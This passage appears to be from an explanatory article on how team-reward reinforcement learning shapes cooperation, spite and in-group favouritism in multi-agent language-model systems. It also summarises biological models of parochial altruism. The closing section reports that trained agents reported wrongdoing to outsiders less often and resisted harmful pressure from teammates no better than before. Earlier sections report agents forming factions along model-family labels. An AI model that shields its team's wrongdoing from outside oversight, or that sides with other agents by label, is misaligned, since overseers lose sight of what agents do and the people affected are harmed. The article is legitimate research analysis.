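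Training may also have improved the agents' understanding of one another. According to *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning made language models better at predicting other players' decisions, and its effects on social behaviour depended on the reward. An agent that correctly predicts that too few others will choose the stag has good reason to choose the hare.

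The caution may also have come from the training formula. For tasks such as growing an investment, Zarov and colleagues wanted agents to avoid risk, so they used a method that penalises near-ruin especially heavily. About a seventh of the environments came from financial services. An agent that learned from trading to prefer a safe return might also prefer the hare. The researchers did not test this link.

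Another possibility is that the behaviour drifted. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate about 38,000 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. It could have picked up generous habits there, or from its earlier training on human text. Nothing in the later training rewarded those habits in games like these, so updates made for other purposes could strengthen or weaken them. The mixture of tasks also kept changing, because the system sampled more often from environments where scores were moving. Drift would produce reversals like those in the public goods game. Someone who stopped at step 100 could have reported that team reward makes agents more generous, and at step 150 that it makes them less generous. A comparison of steps 50 and 200 shows no change.

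Sampling error cannot explain the largest swings. When a game is repeated 30 times, an outcome that occurs in half of the repetitions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which could explain small differences between checkpoints but not a fall from 81% to 31%. However, all the checkpoints come from one training run, so the repetitions measure how much play varies but not whether a second training run would have taken the same path.

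The agents also knew the payoffs only from a written description, and the tokens they won or lost in the games did not affect their training. A language model may respond to the wording or the story as much as to the numbers, and a sacrifice in such a story may predict little about what an agent would do in a task it had learned to score well on.

All eight players were normally copies of one model, so a small change in the weights alters every player at once. Each player's caution then gives the others more reason to be cautious, so the group can change far more than a single agent would among players whose behavior was more stable. The games also don't show how team-trained agents treat strangers. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated sharply when partners varied.

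Piche and colleagues offer a partial comparison. They trained language models on individual reward in the dilemmas themselves, and the models became greedy. Avalon-M1-Mini trained on team reward in other tasks and ended up about as generous as it was at step 50. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in outcome to the reward. A better test would train the same starting model on the same tasks in three ways: as a single agent, in a team with individual reward, and in a team with shared reward. It would repeat each training run several times, then have the resulting agents play with strangers. Until then, the shared reward, the general effects of reinforcement learning, the risk-averse formula and drift all remain possible causes, and more than one may have contributed.

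### How altruism could evolve together with hostility

Even if a team reward makes agents more helpful, they might help only their own team. Biologists and economists have studied a similar pattern in humans, called *parochial altruism*. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how it could have evolved among early foragers.

Each individual in the model inherits two traits. It is either an altruist or not, and either tolerant or parochial (hostile to other groups). An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02, which all 26 members of its generation in the group share. Counting its own share, it loses about 0.009. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant individual gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in total. Parochial individuals forgo this gain. Selection within groups therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

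Each generation, every group meets one other. The chance that the meeting is hostile is

1 − (share of tolerant members in one group) × (share in the other)

Only altruists who are hostile to outsiders fight, because nonaltruists won't risk their lives for the group and tolerant altruists have no quarrel with outsiders. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid fighting. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a share of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighter shares, and the winners' offspring take over the empty places.

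Suppose 40% of one group's members are tolerant and 50% are fighters, while in the other group 60% are tolerant and 30% are fighters. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%. The groups' shares of fighters differ by 20 percentage points, so the chance of war is 0.76 × 0.2, or about 15%. If the weaker group loses, half of those who survived the fighting die.

In simulations with 20 groups, where a quarter of each generation migrated, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In one, most individuals were tolerant and selfish, 4% were parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the other, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance events occasionally moved the population from one to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations.

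Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could have spread without the other. Altruists who never fought would gain nothing for their group in the long run, because Choi and Bowles fixed the size of each group, which produces the same cancellation that Taylor found in viscous populations. Hostile individuals who never fought would only lose the benefits of peace. Individuals with both traits help their group win wars. Such an individual, a parochial altruist, would still have more offspring by switching to another type, even with the higher risk that its group would lose, so its fighting is altruistic in the biological sense.

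The assortment that sustains the altruism comes from which groups fight each other. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight groups with few. A fighter's help to its own side therefore goes disproportionately to other parochial altruists, and the deaths fall disproportionately on other types. Larger groups and more migration weaken the effect, as in other models of group selection.

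Choi and Bowles stress that they have not shown that genes for such behaviour exist. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues write that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. In five studies with 1,121 participants, they tested a cultural version, in which people's preferences adapt to conflict within a lifetime or a few generations. To distinguish generosity from favouritism, they had participants divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and separately between a member of their own group and an outsider.

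Altruism and parochialism both helped predict who would pay to harm a rival group, among German football fans and among American Democrats and Republicans. But in four of the five studies, the more altruistic participants tended to be less parochial, and among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia, the two preferences were unrelated. When the American participants could also help their own side without hurting the other, those who were both altruistic and tolerant tended to do so.

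The evidence that conflict strengthens both altruism and parochialism is mixed. Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbours were more altruistic than those in the interior, but no more parochial. Americans were slightly more parochial towards groups they saw as in stronger conflict with their own, but no more altruistic towards their own group.

In Choi and Bowles's model, hostility spreads because groups gain by destroying other groups, and this mechanism is the important part for artificial teams. Avalon-M1-Mini's training had no equivalent, at least between organisations. The algorithm compared 16 attempts at the same task, but the organisations making them could not interfere with one another. Training would be closer to the model's conditions if it rewarded teams for beating a rival, as in Dota 2, or used a search in which teams could eliminate each other.

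### Favouritism without a team reward

Language-model agents can take sides even when no reward encourages it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families to agree on a leader or on a member to exclude. Each group succeeded or failed as a whole. Agents formed factions along family lines in all 24 experiments where labels showed each member's family, and in none of the 12 without visible labels.

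The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the real models. On average, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Hiding the labels prevented the problem.

The agents may have favoured their own kind as a convenient way to coordinate rather than out of preference. They had to settle on one candidate, and little except the labels distinguished the candidates. However, several groups of agents then coordinated on different labels. No individual agent lost anything by favouring a member of its own family, either.

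In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) compared how much agents favoured their own group when they could and couldn't keep points for themselves. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the usual version of this test, where agents can't keep any points, the group label alone led many models to give their own group more, by a median of about 6 points among the models that responded to it. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2.

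Experience had a larger effect once giving was costly. For 11 of 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of play added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism, and agents extended it to strangers who carried their group's label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented histories. This table gives the resulting favouritism for five models, where a negative number means that the agent gave more to the outsider:

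| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. In the last column, each group had generally favoured its own members, but this particular insider had been stingy to the agent and this particular outsider had been generous. Most of the stronger models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the insider. In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It opened with even splits and so saw only even splits. Giving it an invented history of favouritism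 changed its behaviour.

The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. When Chen described the task in plainer prose, experience no longer affected GPT-4.1-mini, though it still affected the nine stronger models under every wording. This sensitivity to wording is also a reason to be cautious about Zarov and colleagues' games.

Chen's results suggest that favouritism can arise within a single task, from the history an agent has just read, without any change to its weights. An agent that has spent five hours among teammates who help only one another might favour them afterwards, whatever reward it trained on. But the same agent might treat outsiders well if it had seen its teammates do so.

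### Loyalty or neglect

Training made Avalon-M1-Mini less spiteful towards a rival team but did not produce any concern for the wider group. At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team, kept 20% and gave about a quarter to their own team. Later they spent far less on harming the rivals and kept most of the tokens this freed, so the share they kept rose to around half and their team's share to roughly a third. The pool that would have benefited both teams never received more than 1%.

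Agents reported less to outsiders, but they did not become less likely to refuse when teammates pressed them to join in something harmful. Neglect explains both results better than loyalty does. During training, messages to teammates could raise the reward, while messages to outsiders took time and earned nothing. Agents might then stop sending them without wanting to protect the team. A loyal agent might also keep problems inside its team, but it should find pressure from teammates harder to refuse.

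The two explanations predict different behaviour if reporting also helps the team. A loyal agent would still hesitate to expose a teammate, whereas an agent that had only learned to ignore outsiders should start reporting. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward outside reporting in future training, which would be a first step towards distinguishing the explanations. Training a single agent on the same tasks would be an equally useful comparison, because it has no teammates to be loyal to. The researchers cite earlier work in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or gave them other options, so a team may not be necessary for the decline in reporting.
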